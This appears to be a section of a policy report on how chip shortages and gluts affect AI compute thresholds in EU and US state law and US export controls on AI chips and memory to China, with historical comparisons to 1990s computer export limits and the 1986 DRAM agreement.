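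All three state laws add the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. A developer that spent 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold.

### Slower growth delays the crossing

The time a developer needs to reach a threshold depends on how far below it the developer is and how fast its training compute grows:

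years to cross = ln(T ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

A developer will cross a compute threshold in ln(T/C) ÷ ln(g) years, where T is the threshold, C is the compute of the developer's largest model and g is the factor by which that compute grows each year. A developer whose largest model took 10²⁴ FLOP is at one-hundredth of the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It will cross in 3.3 years (4.61 ÷ 1.39) if its compute grows fourfold a year, or in 6.6 years if growth slows permanently to twofold.

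A temporary slump delays the crossing much less. If growth falls to twofold a year for two years and then returns to fourfold, the developer crosses the threshold after 4.3 years instead of 3.3.

A slump also slows growth in the training compute of the leading models, which keeps a fixed threshold closer to the frontier. The American threshold is now about a tenth of the compute of the leading models. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the threshold will fall to a hundredth in 1.4 years. At twofold growth this would take 3.3 years, giving legislators almost two more years before the threshold covers many models far behind the frontier.

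### What 10²⁶ FLOP costs to rent

A glut has the opposite effect on smaller developers, because it lets them afford larger training runs. Nvidia's H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training, or 40% of its 16-bit peak. At that speed, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes about 69 million chip-hours, equivalent to 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. Each $1 drop in the hourly rent per chip cuts the cost of that run by about $69 million.

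Renting an H100 cost about $8 an hour in 2023, when renters could find one, but by October 2024 several marketplaces offered it for under $2, according to an essay that month by Eugene Cheah. The spot index from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, was $2.82 in March 2026. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

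| Date | H100 rent per hour | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 peak | $8.00 | $556 million |
| October 2024 | $2.00 | $139 million |
| March 2026 | $2.82 | $196 million |
| October 2026, transactions | $2.74 | $190 million |
| October 2026, advertised | $3.53 | $245 million |

These prices come from different kinds of sale, and in October the advertised price was 29% above the transaction price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that the firm builds its rental indices by surveying cloud companies and buyers, because contracts run from one month to five years. A developer that needs 32,000 chips for three months would have to negotiate its own price, and the largest developers own many of their chips or rent them for years at a time.

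Part of the fall in rent after 2023 was ordinary progress, because better chips reduce what people will pay for old ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the performance per dollar of the hardware in the largest training runs will improve by about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, a rent of $8 would have fallen to about $6 after a year. It fell to about $2, so most of the drop came from the end of the shortage. Another two years of progress should have brought the rent down to $1.20 by October 2026, but the actual transaction price was 2.3 times as high.

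A return to the trend would let the same budget buy 2.3 times as much training compute. A developer whose compute normally quadruples each year would then cross the threshold about seven months sooner, and one whose compute doubles would cross it 14 months sooner. A developer with $100 million can reach 10²⁶ FLOP if H100s rent for less than $1.44 an hour.

The cost also depends on how much of the chips' peak performance developers achieve. Epoch AI allows for a range of 20 to 60%. At the October transaction price, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $384 million at 20% and $128 million at 60%. An inexperienced developer might save as much through better engineering as from a fall in chip rental prices.

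The EU threshold is much cheaper to reach. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 6.9 million H100-hours, or about $19 million at the October transaction price. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) similarly put the cost at tens of millions of euros. Many companies could already afford that during the 2026 shortage, so a glut would change less at this threshold than at 10²⁶.

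Newer chips have become much more expensive to rent. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median price for the newest group rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. The first increase partly reflects a change in the chips on offer, because Nvidia's B200 and B300 were hardly available to rent in 2024. But the price of the B200 alone also rose, from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks in the spring of 2026, according to one index cited by the investor Tunguz.

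EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for late November. This price is "implied" and far above the others, so it is weak evidence of what developers pay.

### When a threshold is set in dollars

Under the first version of New York's RAISE Act, GPU rental prices could have decided which models the law covered. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a model was covered only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A B200 does about 2.25 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 31 million B200-hours at the same utilisation. On Tunguz's figures, that run would have cost $71 million in early March 2026, too little for the law to apply, and $153 million six weeks later, enough to bring the same model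 under it.

In a glut, the cost test would also have worked against the law's purpose. Cheaper compute would have let more developers train powerful models, while the low cost of each run would have exempted those models. Low compute prices don't make a model less dangerous, though legislators might have wanted the exemption if they saw cost as a sign of a developer's resources.

The amended Act replaced the cost tests with the $500 million revenue test, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Revenue depends much less on the chip cycle than cost does. The leading developers earn many times $500 million, so a bust is unlikely to push them below the threshold.

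The revenue test has a different weakness in a glut, because a start-up with little revenue and a few hundred million dollars from investors could rent enough cheap compute to pass 10²⁶ operations. It would still have to publish reports on its models and disclose safety incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an annual independent audit.

### How many models will cross

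Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The first model above that threshold in its data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

Epoch AI first estimates the compute of each year's largest training run by multiplying the expected investment in the run's hardware by the hardware's performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then uses the pattern of releases since 2010 to estimate how many notable models developers will release and how their compute will compare with the largest run's. Notable models include those that are highly cited, widely used or the best of their time. Finally, Epoch AI draws models at random from this distribution and counts those above the threshold.

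| Assumption for 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models a year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The conservative case is the closest to an investment bust. Companies finish the computing clusters already under construction but build none that are much larger. The count still reaches 61 by 2030, compared with late 2027 in the median projection. A bust of this kind would give regulators a little over two more years before they had that many models to supervise. But the scenario also assumes that fewer developers release models, so lower investment causes only part of the delay.

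If the leaders cut their orders in a bust and rental prices fell, smaller developers could also buy more compute while the largest runs stopped growing. Epoch AI doesn't model this interaction, but its tests of individual assumptions suggest that it could matter, because the number of models above a fixed threshold depends more on how compute is spread across models than on investment in the largest run. That number could therefore rise quickly during a bust. It would not fall when rental prices recovered, because a model that has crossed the threshold stays above it.

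The number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP so far may be below the projected 30. If the largest training runs of 2026 used about 10²⁷ FLOP, the models above 10²⁶ are those with more than a tenth of that compute. Epoch AI's median trend implies about seven such models in 2026, which would bring the total to 17 when added to the 10 expected by the start of the year. This is a rough estimate, and it is hard to check because leading developers now publish fewer training details.

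Regulators may also have to count models differently from Epoch AI, which treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law might treat them as two. The projection also leaves out models that Epoch AI does not consider notable, and this problem grows as the frontier moves further above the threshold. At 10²³ FLOP, far below the frontier, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models but considered only 156 of them notable.

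More models already exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and Epoch AI had identified over 30 of them by mid-2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It could soon have about one employee per model, and some of those models would be far behind the frontier.

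### The computer export limits of the 1990s

American export controls on high-performance computers are the closest precedent for AI compute thresholds. The government measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence to export machines above a set speed to certain countries. AI laws instead set thresholds for the total computation in a training run, but both kinds of threshold have to be revised as hardware improves.

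By 1994 the United States had raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. In January 1996 it divided the world into four groups of countries. Exporters selling to the third group, which included China, Russia and India, needed a licence for computers above 7,000 MTOPS if the buyer was civilian and above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military. Congress then required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to this group.

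Ordinary computers soon passed the 2,000 MTOPS limit. Apple's new Power Mac G4 did so in 1999, and Apple ran an advertisement boasting that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon. The Clinton and Bush administrations raised the civilian limit five times in two and a half years.

| Date | Civilian limit for the third group, in MTOPS | Compared with the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
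| January 1996 | 7,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, and long-run progress explains most of the increase. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, a common rule of thumb at the time, they would have become 16 times faster over that period. A looser export policy and servers with more processors could account for the rest.

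The timing of the increases doesn't follow the chip cycle. The limit stayed at 7,000 throughout the glut of 1996 to 1998, rose during the boom of 1999 and 2000, and more than doubled in January 2002, just after the worst year for chip sales on record. Under the 18-month rule, it should have reached about 35,000 by July 1999. The first increases were therefore late corrections, and this delay did more to make the limit obsolete than any boom or bust. The limit caught up with the trend only in January 2001.

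Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) repeatedly criticised the revisions. In September 1998 they found that a study central to the 1996 decision lacked empirical evidence for its conclusion that the government could no longer control computers of that speed. In August 2002 they found that the administration had not fully assessed the military uses of computers with speeds between the old and new limits. These reviews suggest that frequent revisions to keep up with the market aren't enough unless officials also assess what the newly permitted computers can do.

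By then the auditors had also rejected the measure. Their December 2000 report called the control system ineffective, partly because buyers could link many slower computers into one powerful system. In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which is measured in weighted teraflops.

Training compute doesn't have this loophole, because a developer has to count the work of every chip. But a developer can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, to get much of the larger model's ability with far less compute. New York's original law explicitly covered some distilled models, but the amended version relies on the 10²⁶ threshold. Developers have more reason to use distillation when compute is scarce, so a shortage could increase the number of capable models below the threshold.

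### Ways to keep a threshold up to date

The simplest remedy is regular review. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by January 2027 and every year after that. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, its ratio to the threshold also grows fivefold between reviews, so the process works only if the legislature acts quickly.

The EU's experience shows that a power to act quickly may go unused. In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on a new compute threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a revision, Bertuzzi reported, and the consolidated law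 of July 2026 kept the threshold at 10²⁵.

A threshold could instead move automatically with the frontier. If it were a tenth of the compute of the largest known model, a law would need no revision when all developers' compute grew at the same rate. This would work less well in a bust. Suppose the largest model stays at 10²⁷ FLOP for two years, which keeps the threshold at 10²⁶. A smaller developer can initially afford 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and doubles its budget each year. If the price of renting chips also halves over the two years, that developer can train a model with 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which crosses the threshold. Had the frontier grown fivefold a year, the threshold would have risen to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the same model would be well below it.

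Developers would also find a moving threshold hard to predict, because a rival's unpublished training run could affect whether their model crossed it. Under California's law, officials should prefer definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. A figure announced each year for the next year would meet the first condition, though it would be slightly out of date.

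Revenue tests are easy to apply and exempt small companies even when their models cross the compute threshold, but revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. The state laws combine the two tests sensibly, because small developers above 10²⁶ operations still have to report incidents. The EU does not distinguish developers by revenue, so its choice of compute threshold matters more.

### Better algorithms pull the other way

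The arguments so far favor raising the thresholds, because more developers will cross the present ones, but better algorithms are a reason to lower them. They let developers get the same abilities from less training compute, and Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. After four years at those rates, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve as much as a run between 10 and almost 800 times larger would have with the old algorithms.

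Even the lower estimate is much larger than the effect of the latest swing in rents. H100 rents in October 2026 were about 2.3 times their trend, equivalent to 17 months of algorithmic progress at 1.8 times a year, or six months at 5.3 times a year. A cycle can therefore matter as much as algorithms for a year or so, but algorithmic gains accumulate while rents eventually move back towards trend.

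The right revision depends on what the threshold is for. If legislators want to supervise only the most advanced developers, they should raise it as the frontier moves. If they want to find every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, they may have to lower it, even if many more models then qualify. The AI Act lists both algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons to amend the figure, though one can justify raising it and the other lowering it.

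Using compute only to decide which models to examine first could reduce the conflict. The Commission can already designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP based on its capabilities. To save staff time, it could raise the general threshold and use this power for smaller models that perform unusually well in tests. Evaluators would then have to test models below the threshold too, including those that developers train when a glut makes compute cheap.

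## Export controls in shortage and in glut

Export controls limit who can buy chips, the memory inside them and the machines that make both. They take effect earlier than compute thresholds, which apply to developers who already have chips to train on. Governments rely on sellers to refuse excluded buyers, and the state of the chip market affects how much sellers lose by refusing.

### The American controls in December 2026

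The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the American controls and decides on licences. It released its first broad restrictions on exports of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China on 7 October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools sold to China | Tighter |
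| October 2023 | New performance limits for chips, more tools, more countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | HBM and further tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | Looser |
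| September 2025 | Controls extended to affiliates of listed companies | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access, licences for five more countries | Tighter |

Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 chips to fit just below the 2022 limits. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* replaced the limit on communication speed between chips with measures of computing performance that covered both. A companion rule added more types of chipmaking tools and required licences to export tools to 21 more countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct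 Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more tools.

Most of the reversals came in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, also covered the weights of some advanced AI models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that the bureau told its officials four months later not to enforce the rule. The affiliates rule lasted about six weeks before the bureau suspended it for a year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

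Exporters still need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security normally refuses. Since January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has allowed case-by-case review of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 is eligible for this review. It performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, is well over the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists later changes to the controls, none of which withdraws this policy.

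HBM sold separately also needs a licence. The bureau set the limit low enough to cover every HBM stack in production in 2024. The controls introduced in 2022, 2023 and 2024 on chipmaking tools remain in place.

The newest control, in force since 19 November 2026, targets Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak for 90 days, these could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the EU's compute threshold. The limit doesn't cover the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The same rule requires licences for AI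 chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What a seller loses

Suppose a memory maker can produce 100 chips, spends $4 in cash on each and would normally sell 20 of them to China. In a shortage it charges $20, and buyers elsewhere will take China's 20 chips at $19. Obeying an export control that blocks the sales to China lowers the company's cash profit from $1,600 to $1,580, or by about 1%. In a glut the price is $7 and buyers elsewhere want only 80 chips. The same control lowers cash profit from $300 to $240, or by 20%, at a time when the company may already be unable to cover the cost of its fab.

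The 2025 HBM market resembled the shortage in this example, because American chip designers bought the memory that Chinese customers no longer could. The November 2026 rule also came during a strong market. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Because compute is scarce, those servers and chips should be fairly easy to sell to other buyers.

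A shortage protects sellers from export controls only if other customers want the restricted product. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, and few customers elsewhere wanted it. When the government began requiring licences to export it there in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, although demand for its other chips was higher than ever.

Domestic buyers can also affect how much support a control has. In a shortage, every chip sold to China is one that an American company can't have. In late 2025 Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for scarce AI chips. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. In a glut, those customers could buy all the chips they wanted, so they would have no commercial reason to support such a law.

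### Seven million stacks in one month

The bureau announced the HBM rule on 2 December 2024 but gave sellers until the end of the month to comply. Epoch AI values Samsung's 7 million stacks at about $1.4 billion, which means Chinese buyers paid about $200 for each.

Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, uses eight memory stacks, so 7 million stacks would be enough for 875,000 chips. Each chip performs about 0.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, so together they would equal about 700,000 H100s. If China had about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, it had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. Memory bought in a single month could therefore support new chips equal to about a third of China's compute at that time.

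How long the stock lasted depends on how many chips Huawei could make, and estimates for 2025 differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. At that rate, 7 million stacks would last more than four years. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei expected to make about 300,000 910C chips that year and up to a million dies for all its Ascend chips. Each 910C contains two dies, so a million dies a year would be enough for 500,000 910Cs. These would use 4 million stacks a year and exhaust the December purchase in 21 months.

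SemiAnalysis estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that Huawei's foreign HBM would run out around the end of 2025. It also estimated that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, would produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Samsung had shipped more than three times as many stacks in one month.

Samsung could sell so many partly because it had weaker demand elsewhere. Its newest HBM had not yet passed Nvidia's tests, and Reuters reported that Chinese customers provided about 30% of its HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. By late 2025 a similar rush would have been much harder, because American designers were taking nearly all the supply. A month's notice weakens an export control most when sellers have spare output, as they all would in a glut.

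### A licence policy that loosens in a glut

The H200 policy of January 2026 makes exports depend directly on the chip market. An exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any existing or new order from US customers for its advanced chips, and that production for China won't take foundry capacity from chips for American users. Shipments to China may not exceed half of the product's shipments to the United States.

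An exporter can't honestly make the first of these promises while American customers are waiting for chips. In a glut, no customers are waiting and foundries have spare capacity, so exporters can easily make both promises. The policy therefore becomes more permissive without any change in its wording, just as sellers need Chinese customers more. The bureau can still refuse a licence on other grounds.

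The 50% limit would then matter most. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000, which would add about a quarter to its estimated stock of 2 million H100-equivalents. Because the limit applies to aggregate shipments, it would stop rising but not fall if American buyers moved on to newer chips.

The certification about production capacity mentions foundries but not memory makers, though HBM was the scarcer input when the bureau wrote the rule. An H200 contains almost half as much HBM as a B300, so exporting 500,000 H200s would use enough memory for about 245,000 B300s, if the two chips could use the same stacks. The promise not to delay American orders covers memory supply indirectly, but officials would have to trace any delay to a shortage of HBM.

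Chips made abroad must come to the United States for testing before they go to China, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that they would presumably face a 25% tariff on arrival. China's government can limit sales as well. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said China was rejecting the H200. China may prefer to reserve its market for companies like Huawei even when its AI developers would rather buy from Nvidia.

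### How the shortage pays for CXMT

High memory prices have made CXMT very profitable. According to its prospectus, CXMT lost about 32 billion yuan from 2022 to 2024. Li (2026) reports in *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit* that the company now expects a net profit of 131 to 132.5 billion yuan (almost $20 billion) for the first nine months of 2026. That is about four times those losses and almost four-fifths of what SK Hynix plans to spend on its second Yongin fab.

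CXMT's revenue in the third quarter was 613% higher than a year earlier, and its share of DRAM revenue rose from 5 to 9%, according to 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Most of the extra revenue came from higher prices. If CXMT's prices rose by the industry average, a factor of 3.9 to 4.5, it shipped 58 to 83% more memory. The increase in shipments was probably smaller, because CXMT sells mainly ordinary DRAM, whose price has risen faster than HBM's.

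CXMT's gross margin was 87% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026), and 89.5% in the third. At the third-quarter margin, a chip that sells for 100 yuan costs 10.5 yuan to produce. If its price fell by 75%, as in GF Securities' most extreme scenario, CXMT's gross margin would still be 58%. Idle production lines would raise costs and lower that margin, but the price fall alone would not put CXMT out of business.

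CXMT can invest its profits from the DRAM shortage in HBM, and *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports that it plans to. But the shortage also gives CXMT a reason not to hurry, because a wafer of ordinary DRAM may earn it more than a wafer of HBM, especially while its HBM yields are low. In a glut, CXMT would give up less profit by switching to HBM but would have less money to pay for the switch. The Chinese government can override these financial considerations if it wants HBM for Huawei badly enough.

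CXMT has also started to protect itself against a fall in prices. Its chief executive, Cao Kanyu, said in November that the company had signed long-term supply agreements with several large customers, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times.

### Evidence from 2019 and 2023

In May 2019, during a glut of memory chips, the American government put Huawei on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to obtain licences. Micron had earned 13% of its revenue from Huawei in the first half of its financial year. It stopped shipments but resumed some within weeks, after its lawyers concluded that the rules did not cover certain products. In June President Trump said American companies could sell more to Huawei, and in November the government began to grant licences.

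One would expect this in a glut, when suppliers look harder for legal ways to keep selling. But the United States was also negotiating a trade deal with China, which gave Trump a separate reason to relax the restrictions. The relief was temporary, and in 2020 the government cut Huawei off from most chips made with American technology, even though memory prices were still far below their 2018 peak.

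China took advantage of the glut in May 2023 by barring operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. Micron warned that it could lose a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. Chinese buyers could easily replace Micron because other memory makers had large unsold stocks. Unlike an export control, which costs the seller least in a shortage, a boycott costs the buyer least in a glut.

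Chip equipment makers came to depend more on China during the same downturn. According to SEMI, worldwide sales of chip equipment fell 1% in 2023, from $107.6 billion to $106.3 billion. Sales to China rose 29% to $36.6 billion and sales to the rest of the world fell 12%, so China's share of the market rose from 26% to 34%. Chinese companies were buying tools that export controls still allowed, partly from fear that later rules would ban them.

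The United States tightened its tool controls in October 2023 despite this dependence, and even though American chip companies had openly lobbied against further restrictions that summer. That October it also gave Samsung and SK Hynix, which were making heavy losses on memory, indefinite permission to bring American tools into their Chinese fabs. It replaced that permission with annual licences for 2026, after memory prices had recovered. The main controls have not followed the industry cycle, although the treatment of the Korean companies has.

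The largest relaxation for AI chips, the H200 policy, came during a shortage, when Nvidia could easily sell its output elsewhere. Nvidia's interest in China went beyond short-term sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that leaving the Chinese market to Huawei would help Huawei build a strong rival. Politics also matters. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over overseas sales of Nvidia's chips. A glut would increase the pressure for licences, but these cases don't show that the government would yield to it.

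### Used chips and cheap compute

Export controls are easiest to enforce when a few manufacturers sell new chips directly to large, well-known customers. In a glut, AI cloud companies that ran out of money would sell their chips, often through dealers and auctions. Each resale would make the chips harder to track.

Resold chips could add substantially to China's stock. If owners sold 10% of the roughly 52 million H100-equivalents expected to exist at the end of 2026, and a tenth of those reached China, it would gain about 520,000, equal to a quarter of its stock at the end of 2025. There is no data on how such a resale market would behave, because AI chips have never been through a severe glut.

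Export controls are already difficult to enforce in a shortage. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. In a glut, lower prices would reduce the profit on each smuggled chip, but buyers could get more chips for the same money.

Low rents would also make remote access more attractive. Data centre operators with idle machines would look for customers, and Chinese developers are among the few with unmet demand. The November 2026 rule addresses remote access, but its limit is fixed at 12 million TPP of computing power. That amount will become less useful to Chinese companies as frontier models grow, so the limit, like the old MTOPS limits, will become stricter in practice if the bureau doesn't change it.

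### The price floor of 1986 and the shortage of 1988

An earlier American intervention in the chip trade began in a glut and was still in force when the glut became a shortage. In 1985 and 1986, Japanese companies sold DRAM at very low prices, and most American makers left the business. Under an agreement signed in September 1986, Japanese companies could not sell DRAM in the United States below its "fair market value", which the Department of Commerce calculated for each company from its production costs plus a profit of 8%. Japan also agreed to monitor export prices to other countries, and in early 1987 its trade ministry, MITI, pressed companies to cut production.

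By 1988 DRAM was scarce, and its price per bit rose 45% that year. In *Mismanaged Trade?* (1996), Flamm argues that MITI's guidance on production and investment helped Japanese companies act together and keep supply down. The rival explanation is that the market was going through an ordinary recovery. Demand for PCs had picked up, companies had invested little during the glut, and they had trouble raising yields on the new 1-megabit chip.

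The price floors alone can't explain the shortage, because market prices in 1988 were well above them. If the agreement contributed, it did so mainly by holding back production and investment in 1987. That effect is hard to separate from the caution of companies that had just lost a lot of money, since both would have reduced capacity at the same time. The agreement probably made the shortage worse, but nobody has convincingly shown by how much.

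The economist Douglas Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996) explains how a small, well-organised group of American chipmakers obtained the agreement at the expense of computer makers. The computer makers organised later, and the agreement's 1991 successor dropped the price floors, which had been designed for a glut but lasted five years, through a severe shortage. The bureau designed the H200 policy's conditions for a shortage instead, and they will protect American buyers least in a glut, when sales to China are most tempting.

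Samsung, which the agreement did not cover, was one of the main beneficiaries in 1988. It had entered the DRAM business in 1983 and lost money through the glut, but it had new capacity when prices rose, and its profits in the shortage made up for its earlier losses. CXMT's history looks similar so far. It lost money for several years, then made more than enough in a shortage to cover those losses.

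### Breaking in during a downturn

Mathews (2005), in *Strategy and the Crystal Cycle*, found that new makers of flat-panel displays entered the industry only during downturns. Korean companies entered in the early 1990s, Taiwanese companies in the late 1990s and Chinese companies in the early 2000s. In a downturn, established makers cut investment, and equipment, engineers and technology licences become cheaper. A newcomer that builds then can have a modern plant ready for the next boom. In 2003, for example, the Chinese company BOE paid about $380 million for the display business of Hynix, which badly needed cash.

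CXMT's founders started the company in 2016, when the DRAM market was shrinking, and it began volume production in 2019, during the next slump. Some of its early technology came from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in the slump of 2009. In 2023 CXMT's revenue grew by 10% while Micron's DRAM revenue halved. CXMT lost 16.3 billion yuan that year on revenue of 9.1 billion, a loss that few private companies could have survived.

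A private newcomer invests in a downturn because it expects a good return, and it needs investors who agree. CXMT had backing from local and national government funds that wanted a Chinese source of memory as well as a return. A state-backed company like this may expand in downturns only because it expands all the time, while its competitors stop. A glut would then increase its market share even if it had no talent for timing.

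Export controls remove part of the usual advantage of entering in a slump. Toolmakers short of orders can offer discounts, but they can't legally sell CXMT the restricted machines at any price. A struggling American or Korean company also can't simply sell CXMT its HBM business, the way Hynix sold its display business to BOE. The United States put another Chinese DRAM company, Fujian Jinhua, on the Entity List in October 2018. American toolmakers then withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua's plan for large-scale production stalled even though the industry was entering a slump.

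Chinese makers of AI chips fit the pattern less well. Their sales have grown during a boom, not a slump, because American controls and Chinese policy have kept much of Nvidia's range out of China.

### The case that controls last

The strongest evidence that export controls can last comes from chipmaking tools. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and it has never delivered one to China. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls on other advanced tools in 2023. A glut would reduce toolmakers' sales but not create a new supplier, since a rival would need years to develop such machines. Because ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, it also has less reason than a memory maker to fear that a competitor will take the sales it gives up.

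Without EUV, Chinese foundries have to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which raises costs and usually lowers yields. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips. If Huawei used all those dies in two-die chips like the 910C, it would have 800,000 chips, equivalent to about 640,000 H100s. That would be 2% of the world's deliveries in 2026, which will be about 32 million H100-equivalents. CXMT's projected 2 million HBM stacks would be enough for less than a third of Huawei's 800,000 chips. 박 reports that Counterpoint expects CXMT's share of DRAM revenue to fall as Samsung and SK Hynix sell more HBM4.

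### The case that controls decay

China has bought well over $100 billion worth of chipmaking tools since 2022, and unlike stacks of HBM, these tools keep producing chips for years. Suppliers can restrict the spare parts and maintenance they will need, but Chinese engineers can learn to provide some of both. CXMT now has the cash to try many approaches to HBM, and Huawei announced in 2025 that it would use memory of its own design in its next AI chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It had not yet produced working chips, which the government aimed to achieve by 2028.

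Shortages and gluts both help China's memory industry grow. A shortage brings Chinese memory makers more money, and Chinese chip designers cut off from foreign supplies have to buy from them. During a glut, Chinese firms can gain market share while private competitors cut back. Controls that delay China by a fixed number of years would therefore still leave it with a growing industry when the delay ends.

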